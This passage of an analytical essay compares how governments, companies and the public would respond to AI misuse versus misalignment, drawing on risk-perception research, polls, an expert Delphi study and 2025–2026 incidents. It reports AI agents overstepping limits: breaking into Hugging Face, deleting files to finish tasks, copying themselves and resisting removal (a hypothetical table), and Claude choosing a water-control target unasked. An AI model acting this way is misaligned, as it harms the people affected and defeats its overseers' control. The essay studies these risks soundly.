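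Shared measures that cut both risks by the same fraction do not affect the ranking, even when other measures act on only one risk. Suppose shared measures leave 40% of each risk, and a measure aimed only at misuse then halves the remaining misuse risk. This leaves 20% of the misuse risk and 40% of the misalignment risk, a ratio of 0.5. The ratio would be the same if the shared measures had left 80% or 10% of each risk. A forecaster predicting the ranking can therefore ignore these measures and concentrate on those that affect one risk more than the other.

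### Cases that fit neither category

*Misalignment and misuse* (Grace, 2020) describes Bob, a business owner deciding whether to use an AI system to plan his company's strategy. The system will determine whether his business thrives or struggles. Bob suspects that if people keep making this choice, AI systems will control everything within several hundred years. He uses it anyway, much as businesses buy petrol vehicles even when their owners expect climate change to be catastrophic. Eventually, AI systems devote all the resources in the universe to keeping 21st-century businesses prosperous, which makes the future worthless.

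This is partly misalignment, because the AI systems have goals their makers never intended. But it also resembles misuse, because Bob knew what was likely to happen and preferred it to his business doing less well. Grace argues that the outcome needed both Bob's choice and the system's values, and that an economy could easily produce such outcomes.

Bob does not set out to hurt anyone, so a strict definition of misuse would exclude him. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview of Transformative AI Misuse Risks* (2024) uses a broader definition that covers reckless deployment without adequate safeguards, which could include him. Krueger dislikes having to choose between "accident" and "misuse". He thinks most of the risk AI poses to humanity's survival is "structural", meaning it comes from incentives for somewhat selfish people to accept a danger to everyone in return for a large personal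 benefit. Some of his readers preferred to keep a simple division between harm that an AI system's developers intended and harm they did not.

A structural risk does not have to involve any malfunction. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* gives the example of fossil fuels, which change the climate even though they work as intended and no single person deliberately misuses them.

Bob's case does badly on most of Schubert's conditions. The worst harm is centuries away, no attack or breakdown draws attention to it, and every owner who adopts the AI system gains while the rest of the world shares the harm. Only the slow pace favours a response, since people would have hundreds of years to act.

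How a forecaster classifies such cases can decide the ranking. Here is another invented example.

| | Gross risk | Mitigation share | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear misuse | 8% | 80% | 1.6% |
| Clear misalignment | 5% | 50% | 2.5% |
| Cases like Bob's | 2% | 10% | 1.8% |

If Bob's case counts as misuse, misuse ranks first, by 3.4% to 2.5%, but if it counts as misalignment, misalignment ranks first, by 4.3% to 1.6%. Putting such cases in their own category keeps the ranking from depending on that choice and makes it easier to see that hardly anyone is responding to them.

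### What each side expects to see

If misuse draws the stronger response, we would expect attacks to lead to arrests, new laws and lasting investment in defence. Criminals may try more often as AI improves, but the average attempt should do less damage. When a misaligned system causes trouble, we would expect people to argue about what the incident means while the company makes a quick repair and its competitors carry on much as before.

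If misalignment draws the stronger response, we would expect companies to delay or withdraw products at their own expense after misalignment incidents, and effective fixes to spread through the industry. We would also expect serious misbehaviour by models to become rarer with each generation, even when outsiders look for it. Misuse would continue, as attackers kept finding ways around the safeguards or moved to freely available models, and their victims would still bear most of the harm.

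People who worry about hidden faults also expect reports of misbehaviour to become rarer, so a fall in reports would not show that companies are removing the faults. If companies are removing them, independent investigators who search more thoroughly than the company did should find less and less. If the faults have only become harder to see, these investigators should keep finding serious ones that the company missed, unless the faults are so well hidden that nobody finds them before they cause a disaster.

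## What psychology and opinion studies say about public reaction

How strongly society responds to a danger depends partly on how much it alarms people, and death tolls are a poor guide to public alarm. In *Perception of risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic summarised studies in which people rated the risks of 30 activities and technologies. Students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, as did members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group. Experts ranked it 20th and put motor vehicles first. The experts' ratings closely followed annual deaths, but the other groups' ratings did not.

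Slovic found that two sets of characteristics explained much of how people saw these dangers. A danger scores high on the first, which he called "dread", if people feel they cannot control it, did not choose it, and could die from it in large numbers. It scores high on the second, "unknown", if it is new, hard to observe, poorly understood by scientists or slow to cause harm. Dread mattered more, and the higher a danger scored on it, the more people wanted strict regulation.

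Both characteristics affect how people interpret an accident. Slovic wrote that a train crash can kill many people and cause little stir beyond the victims' families and friends, because people understand trains. A small accident with an unfamiliar technology can cause a huge reaction if people take it as a sign of worse to come. He called this an accident's *signal potential*. His main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, which killed nobody at the time but led to stricter rules and greater public opposition to nuclear power. American utilities had begun cancelling reactors several years earlier, so the accident was not the only cause of the industry's troubles.

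Nobody has placed AI incidents on Slovic's scales in quite this way, but his descriptions suggest where some of them would fall.

| Incident | Type | Dread | Unknown | Likely alarm for its size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals use AI to write scam emails | Misuse | Low | Low | Weak |
| Terrorists use AI to help make a virus | Misuse | High | High | Very strong |
| An AI agent deletes a company's files to finish a task | Misalignment | Low | Medium | Moderate at first |
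| An AI agent copies itself to outside computers and resists removal | Misalignment | High | High | Strong, even if nobody is hurt |

Public reaction varies more within each type of danger than between misuse and misalignment. But among small incidents, which are much more common than large ones, misalignment may provoke the stronger reaction. A small case of misuse usually looks like ordinary crime, while a small case of misalignment, such as the break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, can look entirely new. Schubert's comment about oil spills relied on the same idea, and the effect should likewise fade as such incidents are repeated.

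An incident also has to reach the public in a form that alarms them. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) argued in *The Social Amplification of Risk* that psychological, social and institutional processes can amplify or weaken the public's response to a danger. This could help explain why some events that experts consider minor have large effects on society and the economy. Journalists, campaigners and officials take part in these processes. If an AI company describes an incident as a software fault and a campaigner describes it as an escape attempt, they are competing over its signal potential, or how much it seems to warn of further danger.

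### Harm done on purpose

Misuse also draws people's attention because somebody meant to do the harm. In *Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They're Not* (2013), psychologists Daniel Ames and Susan Fiske tested whether intent changes how much damage people think an act has done. According to Scientific American's *A "Blame Bias" Distorts Our Judgment*, 80 participants read about a chief executive whose bad investment cut his employees' pay. Some learned that he had made a mistake, and others that he had done it deliberately to make staff work harder for future profits (Association for Psychological Science, *Intent to Harm*). The loss was the same, but people who thought it was deliberate judged it more damaging to the employees and their families.

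Ames and Fiske then tested whether the effect extended to simple sums. Participants read about a town with a water shortage, watched a series of costs appear quickly on a screen, such as $80 for lost medical supplies and $600 for lost crops, and estimated the total. The true total was $2,862. In an experiment with 55 people, the average estimate was $2,753 among those who thought nobody had intended the harm and $5,120, or 79% too high, among those who thought a man had deliberately diverted the water. The error persisted when participants could earn money for being accurate.

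The abstract of the 2013 paper reports that people's motivation to blame someone fully accounted for the effect. The Association for Psychological Science describes this as building a case against the culprit. *Perceived intent motivates people to magnify observed harms*, a later paper by Ames and Fiske, introduced ways to measure this motivation directly, because earlier researchers had only inferred it from people's other judgements.

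Legal training does not seem to remove the bias. *The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases* compared judges, attorneys and people without legal training, who rated harmful acts from 1 to 9. All three groups rated deliberate harms as worse than accidental harms matched for severity. The judges and attorneys rated deliberate harms about the same as the untrained group did but rated accidents lower, so the gap between the two was wider among the legal experts.

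Ames and Fiske suggest that this bias may lead policymakers to spend too much on preventing murder and terrorism compared with less intentional harms such as malnutrition and global warming. If they are right, an AI-assisted attack should lead to a stronger response than an equally damaging failure that nobody intended. That would increase the mitigation share for misuse, provided the extra money went to measures that work. But the experiments measured judgements about pay cuts and water shortages, so they are weak evidence of how a government would respond to a catastrophe.

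### When the AI seems to have meant it

A misaligned AI system can also appear to act on purpose. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online experiments on whom British and American participants blame in such cases. Everyone read a short story in which a person and an AI system both contribute to the hacking of bank accounts, then rated those involved from 0 to 100 on questions such as how much blame they deserved. In the second experiment, about 160 people each read one of three versions.

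| What happens in the story | Average blame for the user | Average blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user orders the AI to make money by hacking banks | 87 | 47 |
| The user asks the AI to make money, and the AI chooses to hack banks | 50 | 74 |
| The AI decides to seek power, and hacks banks to pay for it | 49 | 73 |

The first version is misuse and the other two are misalignment. In each, participants put most of the blame on whoever had chosen to hack the banks, so they were willing to treat an AI as a culprit. If deliberate harm looks larger because people are motivated to blame someone for it, as Ames and Fiske found, then harm by an apparently scheming AI might look larger too. Carro and Lagnado did not test this, because they did not ask participants how much damage the hacking had done.

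They did find that a machine attracts less blame than a person who does the same thing. In another experiment they swapped the roles, so that an AI asked a person to make money and the person chose to hack banks. The person got a blame rating of 94, compared with 74 for the AI that had made the same choice. Participants also blamed an AI that pursued power for itself no more than one that followed a harmless request badly, though people who study AI safety would find the power-seeking system far more worrying.

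Other experiments have produced conflicting results on whether people blame machines more or less than humans, and the answer seems to depend on the scenario. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026), a paper on how mock jurors assign fault, reviews several of these experiments. One found that people blamed automated drivers more than human ones. Another found that when a human and an automated driver worked as a team and both made a mistake, people blamed the automated driver less.

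Blame leads to a useful response only if it falls on someone who can fix the problem. When Carro and Lagnado added a developer that had skipped safety tests or ignored their results, participants treated the developer as a major cause of the harm. They held the user less responsible than before, but their view of the AI barely changed. According to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, people in another study expected developers to pay more than users for harm that machines cause. But the paper also describes an experiment, based on real AI failures, in which participants judged the AI's actions to be more wrong than in a comparison case but did not think worse of the organisation, programmers or users behind it. Blame of that kind would put little pressure on a company to change.

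### Whether alarm becomes policy

Public alarm often fades before it produces a law. In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages. At first only experts and interest groups worry about a problem. Then an event alarms the public, and people demand a quick solution. Next they discover what the solution would cost and who would have to give something up. Interest then declines, and finally the problem drops out of the news, though it may return occasionally.

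Downs thought a problem was likely to go through this cycle if it met three conditions: most people do not suffer from it directly, it results from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and it is not exciting enough to hold the public's attention. AI danger meets the second condition, since many people use AI and large companies profit from it. It may not meet the third, because new systems and strange incidents keep it in the news.

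The first condition separates some kinds of misuse from misalignment. AI-assisted fraud hurts many people directly, while misalignment incidents inside a company's own systems hurt hardly anyone outside it. The sacrifices that people discover in the third stage may also differ. Catching fraudsters requires none from most AI users, but making companies delay more capable systems would require large ones from users and investors. On Downs's account, the response to ordinary misuse should therefore last longer than the response to misalignment.

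Downs noted that organisations and programmes created while the public is alarmed usually survive after attention fades and often continue to have some effect. The US government set up the Environmental Protection Agency in 1970, near the height of public concern about pollution, and the agency survived when that concern declined. A short period of alarm about AI could likewise reduce the risk for decades if it produced a capable regulator.

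In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland studied when a sudden event leads to such changes by comparing how the US Congress dealt with earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He defined a potential *focusing event* as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, and affects a particular place or group. Policymakers and the public must also learn of it at almost the same time, so officials cannot quietly deal with it first.

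A terrorist attack fits this definition well. Misalignment often doesn't meet the last part, because a developer may find the problem in its own records and decide when and how to announce it. By the time of the announcement, the company can present the incident as already fixed.

Birkland also found that an event has more effect when an organised group is ready to use it. Seismologists and engineers had long campaigned for better earthquake preparation, and Congress heard a good deal about prevention after an earthquake. Hurricanes had no comparable group, so discussion afterwards was more about relief for the victims. Nuclear accidents led to arguments about what had happened, because the damage was hard to see and supporters of nuclear power could say that the safety systems had worked. A group of researchers is ready to act on misalignment incidents, as one was for earthquakes, but people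 can dispute what happened in these incidents, as they did after nuclear accidents.

Even a familiar kind of accident can lead to a law if it is bad enough. In 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska. Congress had been deadlocked over oil spill legislation for more than a decade, but it passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990. Much of the work on the law was already done, which supports Elmore's advice to prepare before an incident.

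### What people say they want

Polls show strong support for controlling AI. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. They used a *conjoint experiment*, in which people choose between two invented proposals whose features vary at random, so researchers can measure how much each feature affects the choice. Participants chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than proposals that put innovation first. That was about four times the effect of having governments make the rules instead of companies, or of making them internationally instead of nationally.

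The preference for safety appeared in every country, although in China it was too small to rule out chance. It was stronger among people who saw AI as risky or unpredictable. Lundgren and Tallberg compare this with nuclear power, where striking events have changed people's views on regulation, and they expect opinion on AI to shift as people experience its effects. They found that people with high incomes, university education and professional or managerial jobs favoured safety less strongly than others did. These people tend to have more influence on policy, so governments may do less than the average result suggests.

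American polls from the autumn of 2026 had similar results. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on a September survey of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago. In the survey, 64% said AI was developing too quickly and 8% said too slowly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and roughly as many said the same about protecting workers.

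Similar shares of Democrats and Republicans wanted the government to prioritise human control, but fear that AI will end humanity has become more partisan. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026 among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, from 45% to 44%. Campaigners may find it harder to get a law passed on this danger if voters come to see it as one party's cause.

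Gallup (2026) found that the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. AI became much more capable over those years, so public concern did not simply rise with capability.

### Misuse or loss of control

In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 52% of Americans polled were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. The poll followed a series of public warnings about rogue agents, which one would expect to shift answers toward the agents. People were also worried about AI itself, with 73% at least somewhat concerned that future systems could threaten human survival.

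This result does not show that misuse would draw the stronger response, because the pollsters did not ask what people would want done after a misuse or misalignment incident. Someone might worry more about misuse because it seems more likely, in which case their answer reflects gross risk. Or they might expect companies to keep rogue agents under control, so that their answer reflects residual risk, which is what remains after a response to misalignment.

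Other surveys separate misuse and misalignment less clearly. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, analysed a June 2023 telephone survey of 1,506 people in Germany. Those who saw AI as a risk explained why in their own words, and the researchers grouped the answers by theme. The loss of control theme included loss of personal freedom, and another theme combined misuse with ethical concerns and inadequate regulation. Comparing the totals for these themes would be a poor way to judge whether people worry more about criminals or rogue systems.

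Many people who call AI unsafe may not be thinking of misuse or misalignment. In Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), two thirds of Americans said they did not trust AI to be safe, and the main reason they gave was that it produces inaccurate information. A forecaster who used that figure to measure public fear of either danger would overestimate that fear.

No published study seems to directly compare how people would respond to misuse and to misalignment. Carro and Lagnado come closest, but they measured blame. A direct test would describe identical damage to two groups, tell one group that a criminal chose to cause it and the other that an AI system did, and ask what people would pay or give up to prevent it from happening again.

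### What people do about it

People can say they are concerned without giving anything up, and polls that mention a tradeoff usually leave it vague. Quinnipiac found that 86% of Americans support independent safety standards for AI companies even if these slow development. It did not ask whether people would accept higher prices or wait a year for a better medical system.

In a survey of 3,008 registered American voters in late May and early June 2026, described in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026), 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely and did not name AI. Only about 2% thought extinction likely and named AI, or roughly one in fourteen of those who expected extinction. Voters who expected AI to end humanity were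 therefore hardly more likely than the average voter to treat it as a priority.

People who fear AI may not see how voting would help. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% of adults trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, and CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* reports similar scepticism. Voters who think both parties would fail have no reason to choose between them on this issue, however frightened they are. This could change quickly if one party made a credible promise to act.

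Worried people also keep using AI. In March 2026, Quinnipiac found that 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44% a year earlier (HotHardware, *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds*). Over the same year, the share who used it for research rose from 37% to more than half. In Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026), 48% of daily users said they were worried about AI. Their worry may still be sincere, because a person who gives up a chatbot alone loses its benefits and does almost nothing to prevent a catastrophe. The same person might well support a rule that applied to everyone.

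The incidents of the summer of 2026 do not seem to have changed people's general view of AI much. In September, Quinnipiac repeated its question about AI's effect on daily life, and 53% expected more harm than good, about the same as in March. Many people may have thought that misbehaving agents at AI companies had little to do with their daily lives.

Americans are more opposed to AI when it affects their own neighbourhood. In a survey of 1,330 US citizens in February and March, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 49% opposed new data centres in their area and 21% supported them. Annenberg links the scrutiny of data centres to energy costs and local effects, not to fear of catastrophe. Even so, if local opposition slowed construction, it could give society more time to prepare for both misuse and misalignment.

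## Expert estimates with and without mitigation

Opinion polls measure how worried people are about a risk, but not how much that worry would reduce the risk. Saeri and colleagues came closer to measuring this reduction with a Delphi study, a survey in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. In three rounds from September to November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries estimated how much harm each of 24 AI risks would cause over the next five years. They gave one estimate for business as usual, with no new measures against AI risks, and another for a world in which governments and organisations make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce them.

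Participants needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk or governance, and 214 of them completed all three rounds. They rated only the risks within their expertise, dividing 100 points for each risk among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. An expert who put 15 points on "catastrophic" thought a catastrophe 15% likely. The published figures are averages of these probabilities.

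A catastrophe meant more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something harder to measure, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, MIT FutureTech, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology research group that led the study, told the experts to use the highest level that applied. A wave of cyberattacks that killed nobody would therefore be catastrophic if it cost more than $100 billion.

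Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. With pragmatic mitigation, only five risks stayed above 10%, though all of them stayed at 5% or more. Here are the figures for seven of the 24 risks.

| Risk | Business as usual | With mitigation | Proportional fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% | 43% |
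| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% | 39% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% | 47% |
| Environmental harm | about 17% | 12% | 29% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |
| False information | 12.8% | 7% | 45% |

"Power centralisation" means that AI concentrates power and wealth in the hands of whoever controls it. "Competitive dynamics" means a race in which companies or countries release unsafe systems to stay ahead. The last column is the mitigation share if the mitigation happens.

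Saeri and colleagues report that the estimate for misalignment fell by 8 points to 9%, so it started at about 17%. The starting figure for environmental harm and the final figure for false information come from PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*. Both are less certain because this trade press article misreports another of the study's results, naming fraud as the experts' most common concern instead of weapons and cyberattacks.

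### Which risks change places

Mitigation does not change the order of misuse and misalignment. Weapons and cyberattacks, the misuse category with the highest expected harm, score four points above misalignment without mitigation and three points above it with mitigation. The ratio of the two scores rises slightly, from 1.24 to 1.33. Misalignment would rank first only if mitigation removed more than 57% of the risk from weapons and cyberattacks, and the experts expected it to remove 43%.

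The gap between 43% and 47% is too small to mean much. The published figures are rounded, so the true share could be 40% to 45% for weapons and cyberattacks, and 44% to 50% for misalignment. The experts apparently expected pragmatic measures to work about equally well against both.

The experts expected much more progress on competitive dynamics than on misalignment. Their estimates for the two risks were equal without mitigation, but with mitigation the estimate for competitive dynamics was two points lower. One expert argued that AI developers all want to avoid their industry's version of Three Mile Island, because the public and regulators would turn against every company. This expert thought that, with a small push from governments, developers could form a jointly owned insurance company and use it to police one another, but was less confident about rivalry between countries. Another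 expected companies to keep releasing products they knew were harmful, as car and chemical manufacturers had done.

Environmental harm, by contrast, is rated about level with misalignment without mitigation but above it with mitigation, at 12%, the same as weapons and cyberattacks. Inequality and unemployment also rank above misalignment with mitigation, at 11%. The experts' comments suggest that these risks are hard to reduce because data centres will keep using energy and inequality is deeply rooted in the economy.

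The definition of a catastrophe also helps explain these high figures. One expert pointed out that if 1 million software engineers earning $100,000 each were out of work for a year, the loss would count as catastrophic, even if AI made society better off overall. In a ranking based on this definition, that year of unemployment counts the same as 1 million deaths. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds for different kinds of harm may not match.

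The same problem affects the comparison between misuse and misalignment. Some experts wrote that AI-assisted cyberattacks and scams already cost more than $20 billion a year, which adds up to $100 billion over five years. If losses are added up this way, ordinary crime could reach the threshold by 2030 without any single disaster. Misalignment causes less everyday damage that could accumulate. It might rank first if only deaths counted, but the published figures do not separate deaths from financial losses.

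### What the comparison leaves out

Different people rated the two risks. Of the 272 experts, 84 claimed expertise in weapons and cyberattacks and 125 in misalignment. Other specialists would have given somewhat different averages. The 95% confidence interval for weapons and cyberattacks under business as usual is 15.1% to 27.5%, which includes the 17% estimate for misalignment.

Saeri and colleagues asked all the experts to choose the three risks that concerned them most, and 27% picked weapons and cyberattacks. According to PPC Land, 18% picked misalignment. This gives the same order, but the question did not specify how much mitigation to assume.

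The categories also overlap. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers everything from a government's autonomous weapons to a lone hacker's attacks, but leaves out fraud and disinformation, which are also misuse. Dangerous capabilities can cause a catastrophe through either misuse or misalignment, so the experts may have counted the same event under several headings. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) cautions against combining the figures for this reason. The seven starting figures in the table add up to 124%, which is higher than any probability can be, and adding only the misuse categories would not give the total risk from misuse either.

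Business as usual already includes existing defences, and those against misuse, such as police forces and public health agencies, are much older than those against misalignment. Suppose the risk from weapons and cyberattacks would be 42% without any defences. Existing defences would then have removed half of that risk, and existing and new defences together would remove 71%. The study's 43% is the right share for judging what new measures would add, but it understates society's total response to misuse.

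The experts also had different new measures in mind. Saeri and colleagues kept the description of mitigation short because they feared that specifying a budget would sway the answers. One misalignment expert imagined better ways to detect scheming, slower AI progress and compulsory security inside AI companies. Another thought that pragmatic measures would reduce the risk only "by a relatively small amount". A cyberattack expert imagined that all sides would have the same AI tools, so attack and defence would roughly balance. The average of such answers therefore does not estimate the effect of any particular policy.

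Rounding may explain some of the similarity between the mitigation shares. One participant, rating overreliance on AI, noticed that mitigation had lowered the estimates by about five points and wondered how much of this was a bias toward round numbers. If many experts subtracted a round number from each starting estimate, risks with similar starting estimates would show similar falls even if the measures were not equally effective.

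The estimates also predate the misalignment incidents of summer 2026, which could have raised the experts' starting figure for misalignment, their confidence that companies would act on it, or both.

### If mitigation is uncertain

Experts estimate the risk from weapons and cyberattacks at 12% if mitigation happens and 21% if it does not. The residual risk lies between these figures, but calculating it requires the probability that mitigation happens, which the experts did not estimate.

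Let $p$ be the chance of pragmatic mitigation for weapons and cyberattacks, and $q$ the chance for misalignment. In percentage points, the residual risks are $21 - 9p$ and $17 - 8q$. Weapons and cyberattacks fall below misalignment when

$$p > \frac{4 + 8q}{9}$$

| Chance that misalignment gets mitigation | Weapons and cyberattacks rank lower if their own chance is above |
|---|---|
| 0% | 44% |
| 25% | 67% |
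| 50% | 89% |
| 62.5% or more | impossible |

If nobody mitigates misalignment, it ranks first once weapons and cyberattacks are more than about 44% likely to be mitigated. If misalignment is 50% likely to be mitigated, that threshold rises to about 89%. If both risks are equally likely to be mitigated, weapons and cyberattacks stay first whatever that likelihood is. Misalignment therefore moves into first place only if governments and companies are much more willing to act on misuse than on misalignment.

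These thresholds are rough. Because the published figures are rounded, the 44% could be anywhere from about 32% to 59%. The calculation also treats the two decisions as separate, but one law could require safeguards against both risks, which would bring the two chances closer together and make a reversal less likely.

The experts gave most of the responsibility for acting to governments and the developers of general-purpose AI, and judged users and the public the most vulnerable. Peter Slattery, who co-wrote the study, told MIT Sloan that competition leaves companies and governments with little incentive to slow down or invest enough in safety.

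Competition is therefore both the risk in the table that mitigation reduces most and a reason mitigation may not happen. An expert who assumes that companies will make pragmatic efforts is already assuming that the race is partly under control. The mitigated estimates may be accurate under that assumption but too optimistic as predictions. This could matter more for misalignment than for misuse, because the competing companies would have to do most of the mitigation themselves.

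### Why forecasting tournaments give lower figures

Forecasting tournament participants have given much lower estimates. Saeri and colleagues report that these estimates range from 0.01% to 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, forecasters put the chance that AI would cause human extinction this century at roughly 3%.

The tournaments' threshold for a catastrophe is about 800 million deaths, compared with 1 million in the Delphi definition. How much this matters depends on how quickly disasters become rarer as they grow. If each tenfold increase in deaths makes a disaster five times less likely, a 21% chance of 1 million deaths would correspond to a 0.2% chance of 800 million, which is within the tournament range. If that factor is only three, the chance would be about 0.9%, more than twice the highest tournament figure. The Delphi definition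 also includes disasters that cost a lot of money but few lives, which widens the gap further.

Tournament forecasts are predictions that account for whatever response the forecasters expect, while the business-as-usual figures are warnings. This can explain only a small part of the difference, because the Delphi experts' estimate for weapons and cyberattacks fell by less than half even with mitigation.

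The choice of participants probably matters more. Saeri and colleagues wanted specialists who could tell 24 technical risks apart, and did not require a record of accurate forecasting. They note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than "superforecasters", who have such a record. Specialists who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may also be more worried than their colleagues. Saeri and colleagues call their results broadly consistent with those of forecasting websites "within an order of magnitude", which allows an error of up to tenfold.

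If specialists exaggerated every risk tenfold, the ranking would not change, since 2.1% is still more than 1.7%. The order could change if specialists in one field exaggerated more than those in another. The tournament results cannot show whether they did, because AI was treated as a single danger.

### What large companies say about AI risk

Pragmatic mitigation depends partly on companies, and their public documents offer some evidence of whether they are paying attention to the risks. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examined annual reports and other documents, collected mainly in early 2026, from 200 listed companies. These were the world's 100 largest by market value and 100 chosen at random from the next 900. The researchers looked for any statement that recognised one of the 24 risks from the Delphi study, whether or not the company described a response.

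Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged no AI risk. Of the 1,000 largest, an estimated 62% acknowledged none, with a 95% confidence interval of 54% to 70%. This implies that about 65% of the other 900 companies acknowledged none.

Five risks made up more than half of all acknowledgements: discrimination, weapons and cyberattacks, fraud and scams, loss of privacy, and the devaluation of human creativity. Hardly any company mentioned dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics or power centralisation, although the Delphi experts had placed all three among the most severe. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment.

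Misuse seems to get more corporate attention than misalignment, partly because any company can be the victim of hackers or fraudsters. A bank that warns its shareholders about AI-assisted hacking may improve its own security, but that won't stop someone from making a biological weapon. The developers' 15% is more worrying, because the experts held developers mainly responsible for preventing harm. Across all the risks, companies in the roles the experts considered most responsible were no more likely than others to acknowledge them.

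### Does silence mean inaction?

A company may manage a risk without mentioning it. Saeri and colleagues suggest in *Unmitigated?* that some keep quiet to protect a competitive advantage. Others may have little to report. They cite US Census Bureau figures showing that only 33% of American companies with at least 250 employees used AI in January 2026, although the share is probably higher among the world's largest companies. Companies also have no standard common to all of them for which AI risks to disclose.

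A company can also mention a risk without acting on it. In *The AI Risk Observatory*, Jaworski and Sutton (2026) used an AI model to classify 9,821 annual reports from companies listed in the United Kingdom. The share that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025. But only 4.3% of the 2025 reports, about one in ten of those that mentioned AI risk, contained disclosure they considered substantive. Such a disclosure had to explain how the harm could happen and give concrete details of the response, such as specific controls or measurable targets.

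The 4.3% may be a little low because Jaworski and Sutton classified each report by its most common kind of passage, so a report with one detailed passage among several vague ones would not have counted. Even so, most companies that mentioned AI risk said little about how they were addressing it. They wrote most often about strategy and competition (27.4% of all 2025 reports) and cybersecurity (25.7%). Only seven reports in the whole collection disclosed harm that an AI system had already caused.

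Compulsory reporting can lead companies to act, at least on problems other than AI. *Unmitigated?* cites research on a British rule that made listed companies publish their greenhouse gas emissions. Those companies then cut emissions by about 8% compared with similar companies elsewhere in Europe. Most reporting on AI risks is still voluntary, so companies face less of this pressure.

Corporate silence is a poor guide to the chances of mitigation in the calculation above. A few developers and governments could remove much of the risk from both misuse and misalignment even if every retailer and mining company said nothing. The study of the largest companies covers only publicly traded ones, so it leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, whose safety measures matter far more to either risk than those of most companies in the sample.

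## What governments and companies did after AI incidents

AI systems took part in several serious hacks between November 2025 and December 2026. People directed the AI in some of these hacks, and AI agents acted on their own in others. How leading AI developers and governments responded is better evidence of what they do when something goes wrong than corporate reports, which reveal little about it.

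### Hackers who used AI

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state hacking group, which it called GTG-1002, had used Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code in several successful operations. AI did 80–90% of the work. According to *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay from August 2026, the story reached front pages and Congress held a hearing, but the hearing also covered quantum and cloud computing, and by the new year the media had turned to other stories.

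In a more damaging attack between December 2025 and February 2026, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies, including the tax and election authorities. AI did about three quarters of the work. The attacker stole hundreds of millions of records, some of them about victims of domestic violence, and took control of the infrastructure that runs the state of Jalisco's computer systems. The essay calls this the biggest warning of the period before July and says the press and policymakers hardly reacted.

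Attackers also misused Claude to do most of the technical work in a break-in at a large Mexican water utility. Claude took the most dangerous step without being asked. According to the security firm Dragos, the attackers had not set out to reach the equipment that controls the water supply, but Claude identified it as a valuable target and worked out a possible way in. The attempt failed.

On 1 July 2026 another security firm, Sysdig, described JadePuffer, an attacker that uses software to lock victims' files until they pay (ransomware). Sysdig thought this was the first documented case of an AI agent running a ransomware attack from start to finish. Only a few specialist outlets covered it, and JadePuffer was still at large in August.

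### Alarm about attacks that had not happened

The federal government reacted much more strongly to Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026 that was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Kahn and Forlini (2026) report in *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* that the model alarmed national security officials and financial regulators, who feared a wave of AI-powered attacks on banks. The Trump administration, which had taken office intending to remove AI rules, began to change its approach.

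In early June President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to strengthen their networks against AI-powered attacks and to set up a classified process for testing advanced models' hacking abilities. Under the order, developers could also voluntarily give the government access to new models 30 days before release. The order stated that this did not create a licensing system.

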